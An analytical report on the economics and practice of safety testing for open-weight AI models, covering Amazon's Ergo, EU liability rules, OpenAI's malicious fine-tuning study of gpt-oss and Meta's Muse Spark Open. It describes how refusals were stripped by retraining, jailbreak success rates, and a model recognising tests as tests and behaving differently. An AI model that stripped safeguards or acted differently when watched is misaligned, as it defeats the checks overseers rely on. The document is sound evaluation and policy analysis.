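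The argument is weaker for models only slightly behind the best. Amazon reports that Ergo scored 65.4 on the company's own software engineering tests, against 85.3 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 80.8 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But it beat those companies' previous models, which scored 40.8 and 55.3. A developer that tested such a model lightly because it trailed the frontier could end up testing it less than rivals had tested weaker flagships. Coding scores are weak evidence of ability in biology, but they show how quickly an open model can match a recent flagship.

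The number of users also matters much less for rare, severe misuse. A developer should therefore assign an expert in biological weapons to the model whose dangerous capability is hardest to contain, which could well be the open one. Sales figures wouldn't give the company a reason to do this, because a model's revenue doesn't depend on whether the few people who want to build a weapon use it.

Competition adds to the pressure because safety work can take time as well as staff. In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg warns that a policy that slowed American releases by even a month could help foreign models get ahead. He says developers should keep working to reduce biological and chemical risks and adjust their strategy if harmful examples emerge. Adjusting after harm emerges is reasonable for a hosted service, but it comes too late for weights that Meta has already published.

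The essay also promises that, regardless of what a model earns, Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. If the directors can actually stop a release, employees who want to publish an open model will have a reason to finish its tests even when no customer would notice that they were missing.

### Failures that share a company's name

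An open model that causes harm can put the flagship's income at risk if customers connect the two. Birger Wernerfelt argued in *Umbrella Branding as a Signal of New Product Quality* (1988) that a company that puts a trusted name on a bad new product stands to lose some of the trust in its old ones, which gives buyers a reason to believe the new product is good. By this reasoning, a model called Amazon Ergo should get more careful treatment than the same model under an unknown name. Wood's case for Ergo rests partly on trust in Amazon, so a scandal would weaken one of the main reasons to choose it over a Chinese model.

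Companies take their reputations seriously. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing includes the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to investors. One model's failure can also affect news coverage of everything else a company does. When Zuckerberg published his essay, the headline of *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) added that a Meta model had hacked another company days earlier.

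But two failures of open models suggest that a developer can get bad headlines and still lose little business.

On 15 April 2024 a research team at Microsoft published WizardLM-2, a family of open models built on other developers' weights. The team took the models down about a day later and apologised on X, saying it had "accidentally missed an item required in the model release process". The missed item was toxicity testing, which checks how readily a model produces abusive or hateful text. The team promised to finish the test quickly and release the models again. By then other people had downloaded the weights and were posting copies, which the Apache 2.0 licence allowed.

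Microsoft lost the benefit of the launch, and the team had to admit its mistake publicly. It apparently never put the models back up. There is no known fine, lawsuit or loss of customers, and Microsoft's main AI products at the time ran on OpenAI's closed models, which the withdrawal didn't affect. The missing test can't have been expensive if the team expected to finish it quickly. Microsoft already required the test, but its release check failed to keep the weights private until the test was done.

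The other case involved Gemma, Google's family of open models. At the end of October 2025, US senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, complaining that Gemma had answered a question about her by inventing a sexual misconduct allegation and citing links that did not support it. She urged Google to shut the model down until it could control it. Within days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models. Google said on X that it had never meant Gemma to be a consumer tool for factual questions, and that developers could still reach it through Google's programming interface.

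Google lost one way of showing Gemma to developers and had to answer Senator Blackburn, who also accused the company of political bias. Its flagship, Gemini, stayed online. Earlier that October, the activist Robby Starbuck had sued Google for defamation, seeking at least $15 million, and his suit concerned Gemma as well as other Google models. Blackburn's complaint was about Google as a whole, so the damage spread beyond Gemma, but it was mostly political rather than commercial. Google's reply also showed how a company can limit the damage by telling the public that the open model is a tool for developers, not the product they know.

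Both withdrawals removed an official source, but existing copies kept working, and Gemma's official downloads also stayed available. Both failures involved offensive or false text, which people have come to expect from language models. The effect on a developer's reputation could be very different if investigators traced a mass poisoning to its open model, but no company has yet faced that.

In the simple model, this spillover is an extra loss for the open model, equal to some fraction of the $600 million in flagship sales at risk. The table assumes the same p0 and k as before.

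| Model | What the developer stands to lose | L ($ million) | Best spend ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model | All of the $500 million harm | 500 | 17.0 |
| Open model | A tenth of the harm | 50 | 5.5 |
| Open model | A tenth of the harm and a tenth of the flagship's sales at risk | 110 | 9.4 |
| Open model | A tenth of the harm and half of the flagship's sales at risk | 350 | 15.2 |
| Flagship | $50 million of harm | 50 | 5.5 |
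| Flagship | $50 million of harm and $600 million of sales | 650 | 18.3 |

The WizardLM-2 and Gemma cases suggest the fraction is near zero for failures of their size. If it were also near zero for worse failures, a shared brand would add little to an open model's safety budget. A company might still fear the worst case enough to spend heavily, and it has more reason to do so the more its flagship earns. This is one way a flagship's income could pay for safety work on a free model.

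### Where the EU's open-source exemption stops

A government can hold a company responsible for a model even if the model earns no money. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, including those that give their models away. Constantin explains that the Act exempts free and open-source models from part of Article 53, unless they carry what it calls systemic risk.

The exemption mostly removes paperwork. A developer that qualifies doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on its model, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The Act requires adversarial testing, work to reduce serious risks, incident reports and cybersecurity only for models with systemic risk, whether or not their weights are public. Closed models below that level don't have these duties either, so the exemption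 does little to reduce the testing budget for an open model.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, although the developer can contest this. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per token for each active weight, meaning each weight the model uses for any one token. Ergo has 55 billion active weights, so it would pass the threshold after about 30 trillion training tokens. Muse Spark Open has 42 billion and would pass it after about 40 trillion. Alibaba trained Qwen3, an open-weight family from 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, so the largest open models are probably near or above the threshold.

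The exemption also depends on the licence. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence does not count as free and open-source for this purpose if it restricts use to non-commercial projects or requires large users to buy a separate licence. Meta could therefore lose the exemption because of Muse Spark Open's commercial terms, even if the model fell below the systemic-risk threshold.

The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the maximum depends on the whole company's turnover, a free model can expose its developer to as large a fine as a flagship can. If Meta's advertising brought in $59.36 billion every quarter, 3% of a year's total would be about $7 billion. The fine is for breaking the Act's rules, not for the harm itself, and the Commission may rarely come near the maximum.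 But if a serious flaw in the open model brought even a 5% chance of a $1 billion fine, L would double from 50 to 100, and the best spend would rise from $5.5 million to about $9 million.

Regulators can restrict a hosted service more easily than they can restrict weights. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot because of how the Chinese company handled personal data. The weights of its R1 model stayed available for download, and other companies kept hosting them. A similar order against ChatGPT would cut off OpenAI's revenue from it in the country that issued the order. The developer of a closed flagship therefore risks losing revenue to such an order, which would barely affect an open model that earns its developer nothing.

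### Liability for software that companies give away

The EU's new Product Liability Directive comes closer to making a developer pay for the harm itself. EU countries must apply it to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses.

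The directive excludes free and open-source software only if someone develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. A university group that posts a model for other researchers would probably be exempt. If a company then builds that model into a medical product and sells it, the company is liable for the model's defects and the university group is not. Supply can be commercial even when the customer pays nothing. Amazon sells the service of running Ergo, so it could hardly claim the exemption just because the model is free. It is less certain how courts will treat a company that publishes weights mainly to gain influence or recruits. Amazon released Ergo eight days before the deadline, so the older rules may well cover it, unless courts treat each later download as a new supply.

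Even for a commercial release, the developer is liable for only part of the harm. The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. A company that loses millions of dollars to malware can't claim under it. Victims also have to find out which model caused the damage. The developer of a closed model may have records of the requests, which a court can demand, but someone who runs an open model on a home computer may leave no such records.

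Tampering makes a claim harder still. A person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and supplies it to others becomes the manufacturer of the modified version. The developer of an open model could argue that whoever removed its safeguards is now responsible, and that person may be anonymous or have no money. A victim could reply that the developer should have foreseen such an obvious alteration, and that a model whose safeguards can be removed in minutes was defective from the start. European courts have yet to rule on the victim's argument. If they reject it, developers will have little legal reason to pay for safeguards that survive tampering. According to Millward, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has already taken a similar position on Ergo, saying that customers who download, alter or host the model themselves are responsible for evaluating and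 safeguarding it.

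## What extra safety work did OpenAI do before releasing gpt-oss?

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a copy of the model to be as dangerous as it could make it, and outside experts criticised the method. It also delayed the release by about three weeks to run more safety tests. This extra work mostly measured how dangerous the model could become and did little to make it less dangerous. The closed models OpenAI launched that summer had protections that run on the company's own servers, but gpt-oss could not have those protections.

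### Two delays

In January 2025, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek succeeded with its open models, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness, according to Fortune (2025). He announced the open model in March. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, called it "our first since GPT-2" in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. Lightcap gave commercial reasons for the model, saying that startups and developers wanted models they could adapt and run on their own machines.

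OpenAI first planned to release the model in early summer. On 10 June Altman delayed it, writing on X that the research team had done something unexpected that was worth the wait. He did not mention safety. On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, he postponed it again without giving a new date, to allow time for "additional safety tests" and a review of high-risk areas. He explained that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back". Aidan Clark, who led the research on the model, wrote that it "can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not retire it as it retires old closed models.

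OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August. The release had been planned for June, and OpenAI gave safety as the reason for only about the last three weeks of the delay.

METR, one of the outside reviewers, confirms that OpenAI did additional safety work. OpenAI asked the reviewers to suggest only changes it could make within 14 business days, then ran new experiments in response to their advice. METR does not date its review, but 14 business days from 11 July would have ended on 31 July, which fits the release date well. The July delay may also have had a commercial reason. Moonshot published Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model, on the day Altman announced the delay, and OpenAI may have wanted time to improve its own model in response.

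### How OpenAI attacked its own model

Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released model refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI point out that refusal rates are a poor measure of the risk from a model that attackers can retrain. They tried to find the most harm that anyone could get from gpt-oss-120b by retraining it, which they call malicious fine-tuning.

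OpenAI imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least $1 million but less than $10 million. It assumed this attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

Computing costs alone might not have stopped such an attacker. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $4.2 million, within the imagined budget. An attacker would also have to pay for failed experiments, but the main obstacles would probably be expertise and data.

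The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it still did about as well on general science questions.

OpenAI then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity. The researchers taught the biology version to search the web while it worked, because browsing had raised earlier models' scores on similar tests. Its training data included public biology questions, material that OpenAI had built with experts, and laboratory procedures with deliberate mistakes for the model to find. The researchers added more of these procedures because in early experiments the model had trailed human experts most at finding mistakes.

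OpenAI trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into software or decoding data to find a hidden string. The model could use a terminal with standard security tools and a browser that blocked websites with the solutions.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, also covers AI systems that speed up AI research. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune for that risk because gpt-oss was far from the danger threshold and had already been trained extensively on software tasks. They also did not attack gpt-oss-20b, the weaker model.

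### What the altered model could do

OpenAI compared the biology version with its own o3, a leading closed model it had released in April, and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The table shows how the biology version did on OpenAI's four main biology tests. The expert scores come from people with doctorates and laboratory experience, but OpenAI calculated them differently from test to test.

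| Biology test | Expert mark | gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning | Against the rival open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | 20% | Above the mark, below o3 | No clear difference |
| Multiple-choice questions on obscure practical knowledge | 80% | Below the mark, about level with o3 | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: correcting mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below the mark and below o3 | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
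| TroubleshootingBench: correcting mistakes in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below the mark and below o3 | Clearly above all three |

The released gpt-oss scored zero on the long questions because it refused to answer them. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology version's improvement to removing refusals and giving the model a browser. Specialised training added little, which is reassuring about well-funded attackers, but removing refusals is cheap, so the result is less reassuring about attackers with less money.

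SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies risks from biotechnology, tested the model separately. On its four automated tests, the altered gpt-oss averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. SecureBio also tried longer design tasks and attacked the model by hand. Overall, it judged gpt-oss less reliable and less thorough than o3.

The cybersecurity training had less effect. On professional-level challenges, the altered model scored 3 percentage points below o3, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was small enough to be chance. Neither version of gpt-oss nor o3 solved any of five simulated network attacks without help. The altered model mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly, misusing tools or stopping too early. An attacker could run it repeatedly, but Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 attempts at each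 professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching downloaded code for weaknesses could make that many attempts, but someone trying to break into a live system probably couldn't without being noticed.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the "High" threshold in either field, even after this training. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues write that the results "contributed to our decision to release".

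### How much the results prove

The conclusion depends partly on o3, which OpenAI had rated below High. But o3 was close to the High threshold. METR notes that it beat the expert baselines on all of the four biology tests OpenAI used at the time except ProtocolQA. An altered gpt-oss somewhat weaker than o3 could therefore still be fairly near the threshold.

The definition of High concerns whether access to the model lets novices do more in a laboratory, and none of these tests measured that. Most used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous work. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools simple, so a determined attacker might do better. An attacker might also continue the model's basic training on the biology texts that OpenAI had removed.

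The result also reflects the training methods of mid-2025, and anyone who still has the weights can try later methods on them.

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss added much biological risk beyond existing open models. It first compared the model mainly with DeepSeek R1, which generally scored lower than the altered gpt-oss in SecureBio's tests. It later found that two newer models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, had largely caught up. Qwen 3 Thinking came out on 25 July, during the delay. OpenAI's reassuring answer on marginal risk was therefore partly due to other companies' releases rather than changes to its own model.

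The comparison probably understated what the rival models could do, because OpenAI did not maliciously fine-tune them and ran them without a browser in its own tests. This makes the case for low marginal risk in August 2025 fairly strong. Wallace and colleagues still advise developers to consider absolute risk too, because small increases add up over many releases.

The study also showed that one of OpenAI's precautions had little effect. OpenAI had filtered the training data for dangerous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model that scored similarly on general tests but had not had its biology data cut in this way. With o4-mini's refusals removed, the two models did about equally well on biology. The filtering seems to have been much less thorough than in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, which removed nearly all text on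 the dangerous topics. OpenAI reused a filter from GPT-4o instead of developing a new one for gpt-oss, even though it could not recall the model's weights after release.

### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its fine-tuning method before it finished the study. The reviewers received a draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and early results from a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini, and had an hour to question the researchers. They could therefore influence the malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss, which is more useful than reviewing a finished report.

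Their task was narrow, however. Besides setting the limit of 14 business days, OpenAI wanted only suggestions on how to draw out or test for dangerous abilities relevant to catastrophic risk. METR says it did not assess the model's overall abilities or the merits of releasing the weights.

The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. METR was concerned about ProtocolQA, the one test o3 had not passed, because a faulty result there could have changed a model's classification. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and ran all the models again. OpenAI also improved the study by adding the training data on faulty laboratory procedures and building TroubleshootingBench, whose procedures were not available online for models to memorise.

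Creating that new test took a fair amount of skilled work. Scientists wrote up more than 100 procedures from their own laboratories, OpenAI kept the best 52, and 12 people with doctorates answered questions about them to set the expert baseline. The reviewers' advice led to real spending, although OpenAI also used the test on GPT-5, which it released two days after gpt-oss.

OpenAI rejected three of the most urgent recommendations. The first was to give the model several attempts at every test and keep the best. OpenAI had done this on some tests and expected little gain on the others. The second was to drop ProtocolQA from the risk thresholds because it reflects real laboratory work imperfectly, but OpenAI thought this would leave a large gap. The third was to measure how far an open model could fill in the answers that closed models refuse to give. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely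 refused its mostly harmless test questions, so the comparison would reveal little.

METR had made 17 of the 22 recommendations. It judged that OpenAI had implemented five of METR's six most urgent ones and partly addressed the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not disclose them or the reasoning behind them.

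OpenAI may well have decided in advance which test scores would rule out releasing gpt-oss. Without seeing those thresholds, nobody outside the company can check whether it did or tell how close the model came to failing.

METR also was not asked what someone with a larger budget than OpenAI's hypothetical attacker could do. It gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for legitimate work and publishes the new weights, which someone else could then misuse without paying for the retraining.

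METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says the process did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. The reference concerned OpenAI's response on the thresholds, the only urgent point still unresolved.

### What the closed models got instead

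OpenAI released three important closed models around the same time as gpt-oss: o3 on 16 April 2025, ChatGPT agent on 17 July and GPT-5 on 7 August. ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and carry out tasks on a computer, came out while gpt-oss's safety tests were still pending, even though OpenAI considered the agent more dangerous. As a precaution, OpenAI treated both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology.

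OpenAI could release those models because they ran on servers it controlled, where its classifiers checked conversations for dangerous biology. It had no such protection for gpt-oss, so it had to show that the model stayed below High even with its refusals removed.

| Safety work | gpt-oss | OpenAI's closed models in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training for maximum biological and cyber ability | Yes, in full | A preliminary version on o4-mini |
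| Outside review of that training | Yes | No separate review known |
| Detailed comparison with rival open models | Yes | Not a main part of the risk assessment |
| Removing refusals to measure hidden abilities | Yes | Yes |
| Training to refuse dangerous requests | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's standard tests for severe risks | Yes | Yes |
| Outside testing of the model itself | Yes, by SecureBio | Yes, by several organisations |
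| Monitoring for biological misuse after launch | Only by whoever hosts the model | Yes |
| Attacks by outsiders on the monitoring system | No | Yes, for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 |
| Account bans and later corrections | Not for downloaded copies | Yes |

Even the work specific to gpt-oss relied on OpenAI's other projects. The researchers used the training software behind OpenAI's o-series reasoning models, browsing data from its Deep Research product, and a method for removing refusals that OpenAI had also applied to ChatGPT agent. A company without those projects would have had to pay much more for the same study.

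OpenAI mostly held gpt-oss to the standard of o4-mini, a similarly capable model, on ordinary safety tests. The gpt-oss models resisted known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) about as well as o4-mini and generally did better on a harder set of realistic harmful conversations. They were worse at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. In a test of facts about people, gpt-oss-120b gave false answers to 49% of questions, compared with 36% for o4-mini.

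OpenAI said that the weakness in following instructions needed more research and that developers could train the models further themselves. It attributed the false answers to the models' smaller size. It also warned developers not to show users the models' unfiltered reasoning, which it had deliberately not trained to look safe. That choice was sensible, because penalising bad reasoning can teach a model to hide it, but it left more of the safety work to developers who build products on gpt-oss.

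OpenAI therefore concentrated its extra effort on rare, catastrophic misuse, where being unable to recall the model matters most. It accepted some everyday faults that would annoy paying customers. Both choices roughly fit the arguments about irreversibility and revenue.

It is much harder to say which model had the larger safety budget before release. The seven-figure sum in the study is a hypothetical attacker's budget, and OpenAI has not said what it spent. If its experiments used $1 million of computing at $2 per chip-hour, they took 500,000 chip-hours, nearly a quarter of the amount used to train gpt-oss-120b. The staff, the experts and the new test would have added to the cost.

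OpenAI also reported 5,000 hours of red-teaming for GPT-5, with outside partners including the American and British governments' AI testing bodies. At an assumed $200 an hour, that labour would have cost $1 million, not counting the cost of building and testing the misuse monitors. METR also evaluated GPT-5 itself, but reviewed only a method for gpt-oss. The rough figures for the two models are too close and too incomplete to show which one OpenAI spent more on for safety before release.

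The one public sum is the $500,000 in prizes that OpenAI offered at the release of gpt-oss to people who found new faults in gpt-oss-20b. It had offered $25,000 that July to the first person to find a single jailbreak that defeated all of ChatGPT agent's biological safeguards. The contests had different aims, and OpenAI paid many other testers of its closed models, so the twentyfold difference is weak evidence about total budgets. But the gpt-oss prizes do show that OpenAI was willing to pay for some safety work on a free model even after the release, when the results could no longer change the published weights.

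### Would OpenAI do the same again?

OpenAI may have made a special effort on gpt-oss because the release was unusual. OpenAI had not published the weights of a language model since GPT-2 in 2019, and Altman said in July 2025 that the process was new to the company. Critics were also watching it closely. In April, the *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, down from months. A disaster caused by its first open model in years would have been especially embarrassing, and publishing a study of the risks was a good way to answer critics.

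However, some of the costs do not recur. OpenAI now has the attack method, the training data and the new biology test, so it could examine another open model just as carefully for less money.

OpenAI's later open releases are weak evidence of whether the extra safety work was a one-off. In October 2025 it published gpt-oss-safeguard, two versions of gpt-oss that sort content by rules the user supplies, for example to help a website moderate posts. OpenAI had worked on the release for months with ROOST, a nonprofit that supports open safety tools, according to its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*. It ran its ordinary safety tests on the new models in case people used them as chatbots, but it did not repeat the malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) explains that the company had added no biology or cybersecurity data, so the earlier worst-case study "cross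 applies".

That was reasonable, because anyone who wanted to build a dangerous model could already start from the original gpt-oss, so another expensive study would have protected almost nobody. The release shows that OpenAI reduces its testing when the marginal risk is close to zero, but not what it would do with a more capable model.

In April 2026 OpenAI published Privacy Filter, which finds names, addresses, passwords and other private details in text so that people can remove them. It has 1.5 billion weights, about 1% as many as gpt-oss-120b, and it labels words instead of writing answers. It would be hard to justify spending a million dollars to test whether such a model could help someone build a weapon, and the model card (OpenAI, 2026) has no section on malicious fine-tuning. The card covers likely failures, such as missing uncommon names or performing worse on languages other than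 English, and includes tests with deliberately difficult inputs.

OpenAI does not seem to have released a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss by December 2026. The recent entries on its list of releases, such as GPT-6.1 Sol in September and GPT-6.1 Terra in October, are closed products. The objection remains untested because OpenAI has done this work only once, for the only open model since GPT-2 that clearly needed it.

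A successor to gpt-oss with abilities similar to GPT-5's would probably fail the standard that gpt-oss met, because OpenAI already treated GPT-5 as High capability in biology. Wallace and colleagues wrote that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued, and that developers would then probably need new safeguards, such as ways to stop people from training a model for certain tasks. OpenAI could repeat the 2025 study to help decide whether to publish such a model, but doing so would not make the model safe to publish.

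## What changed when Meta opened the weights of a model it already sold?

Meta published the weights of Muse Spark in October 2026, after running versions of the model on its own servers for six months. This is probably the nearest thing to a controlled comparison of open and closed safety work, because one company prepared both forms of nearly the same model. Meta says it gave the open version extra safety training, but at launch it disclosed much less about how it tested that version than it had for earlier hosted versions. Meta had judged those earlier versions potentially dangerous without safeguards, and anyone who downloads the open version can try to remove its safeguards.

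### From Meta's servers to public downloads

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April as the model behind its Meta AI assistant and kept the weights private, unlike those of its earlier Llama models. The Llama models had met with a lukewarm response, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would also include new open models.

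Muse Spark itself stayed closed. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, its policy on catastrophic risks, either the chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, or the director of alignment and risk decides whether to approve a release.

In July Meta extended access to outside developers with Muse Spark 1.1, and on 5 August it launched Muse Spark 1.2, again on its own servers. Five days later it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse Spark, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Hugging Face, 2026). That day Meta also promised to open Muse Spark 1.2 "in the next few weeks", according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Muse Spark Open came out on 15 October, 71 days after Muse Spark 1.2 launched and 66 days after the promise.

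By then Meta had also released Muse Spark 1.3, and many observers suspected that the open model was a newer one that safety training had broken. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks it is much more likely to be Muse Spark 1.2 with added safety training, in which case it would have dropped only one point on a general index of ability. Meta's engineers support this reading in PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026).

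### What Meta found in April

Meta's framework sorts models by what they could do without safeguards. A model is high risk if its release could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping a small group with modest skills do complex work on chemical or biological weapons. Meta may release such a model only if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". The safeguards must suit how Meta plans to release the model, so a model can qualify for use on Meta's servers but not for the release of its weights.

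Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, placed the model without safeguards in the high-risk category for chemical and biological weapons. It rated the risks of cyberattacks and of losing control of the model as moderate or lower, even before safeguards. Muse Spark scored 87% on ProtocolQA, the test of mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's altered gpt-oss had scored below the expert mark of 54% on the same test. The gap is large, though the two companies may have run the test differently.

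Meta then made the model refuse dangerous questions, set up systems to detect and deter people who kept asking them, and monitored users' behaviour over longer periods. With these protections, the model refused 98% of one set of biology questions, compared with 95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Meta concluded that the remaining risk was moderate or lower and that the model could run in Meta AI.

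The report also contains evidence about marginal risk from Meta's comparison of Muse Spark with three unnamed open models. Meta tested the models on what it calls high-risk bottlenecks, presumably the hardest steps in preparing an attack.

| Bottleneck test | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
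| Operational execution | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

One open model was therefore already about as capable as Muse Spark on these tests. Releasing Muse Spark's weights in April might have added little biological risk, although it would have given attackers a second model, and a better one for chemistry. Meta could have used this comparison to argue for an open release, but it kept the weights private.

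### Why the same safeguards do less for published weights

Of the three protections, only the refusals come with the weights. The other two depend on Meta seeing what users do, which it can't when they run the model on their own computers. Doing so no longer requires a data centre. According to Meta, two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold all of Muse Spark Open.

The April refusal scores are also hard to apply to an open model, because Meta measured them on the deployed system rather than on the model alone. In a separate test of the model alone, an automated attacker that adapted its requests over several turns got Muse Spark to break Meta's content rules, which cover much more than weapons, 45% of the time. Someone who needs several attempts to get past a hosted model's refusals may attract attention and lose their account, while someone with a downloaded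 copy can keep trying.

Meta can also repair a hosted model. Outside testers found a handful of working jailbreaks before the April launch, and Meta had fixed most of them in Meta AI by then. It can't make users of Muse Spark Open install such a fix. Other people also already distribute copies, such as Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, which repackages the weights to run on local machines.

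Mistakes in testing matter more once the weights are published, for the same reason. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any model it had examined before. Meta's follow-up found that this affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch. If Meta was wrong about that, it could still tighten the safeguards on the hosted model, but not on published weights.

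### What Meta added for the open version

In its launch post, Meta writes that open weights carry their own considerations and that Muse Spark Open has "additional safety post-training for that reason". Post-training is the later stage of training, which shapes how a model responds. According to the model card, as Lambert quotes it, the additional training is meant to make the model "more robust against misuse as a standalone model without system guardrails". The card also recommends that anyone building a product on the model add guardrails suited to that product, which honest developers may well do but someone who wants help with a weapon won't.

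Meta has not said how much training it added, what it cost or how many people worked on it. Earlier results suggest that Meta may not have needed to add much. In Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026), version 1.1 refused 97.7% of the same biology requests. The report labels that score as coming from the model without the safeguards on Meta's servers, so refusals were probably strong before Meta prepared the open release. The success rate of jailbreaks on one general test had also fallen, from 25.2% for the original Muse Spark to 0.5% for version 1.1. The one-point drop in general ability that Lambert mentions is also consistent with light training, although thorough training done skilfully might not reduce ability any more than that.

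The kind of training matters more than the amount. According to PyTorch, Muse Spark Open has the same base model as Muse Spark 1.3, meaning the product of the long first stage of training, in which a model learns most of what it knows. So Meta did not train a separate base model for the open release on data with dangerous material removed. It may have filtered the data for both models, but the only work it describes as specific to the open version came later, at the stage of training that attackers can undo most easily.

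Retraining the model is also easy to set up. On the day of release, Meta provided support for Muse Spark Open in TorchTitan, software for training large models. This included support for reinforcement learning, the method OpenAI used in its malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss. Businesses have good reasons to adapt a model to their own work, and attackers could have written the software themselves. But it would be odd to assess the safety of such a release by looking only at the version Meta trained.

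### Thinner reports than for the hosted versions

The safety section of the launch post is about 100 words long. Meta writes that the results show "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and that the model met the thresholds its framework requires for release. Meta refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon". That report does not seem to have appeared by early December, seven weeks later, though Meta may have published it quietly.

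| | Muse Spark, April | Muse Spark 1.1, July | Muse Spark Open, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main safety document | Report of over 150 pages | Report of over 110 pages | Model card, with a full report promised |
| Chemical and biological risk before safeguards | High | High | Not in the launch post |
| Cyber risk before safeguards | Moderate or lower | Possibly high | Not in the launch post |
| Conclusion after safeguards | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Met the thresholds for release |
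| Outside testers | Apollo Research and others | Gray Swan and others | None named in the launch post |

Meta has been late with a report before. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) listed the April report among the things Meta was presenting on launch day, but the full report is dated 20 days later. The open version has gone more than twice as long without one. Meta also wrote a separate report for Muse Spark Contemplating, a hosted variant that coordinates several copies of the model on hard problems. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* concludes that the variant stays at the same risk levels as Muse Spark. Publishing the weights is a much bigger change than letting copies of a model work together.

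The April version of Meta's framework commits the company to a report for every closed or open release of a frontier model, and to a prompt update when a change materially alters the risk assessment. It gives the move from closed to open release as an example of such a change. The October post cites a policy with a different name, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, so the commitments may have changed too.

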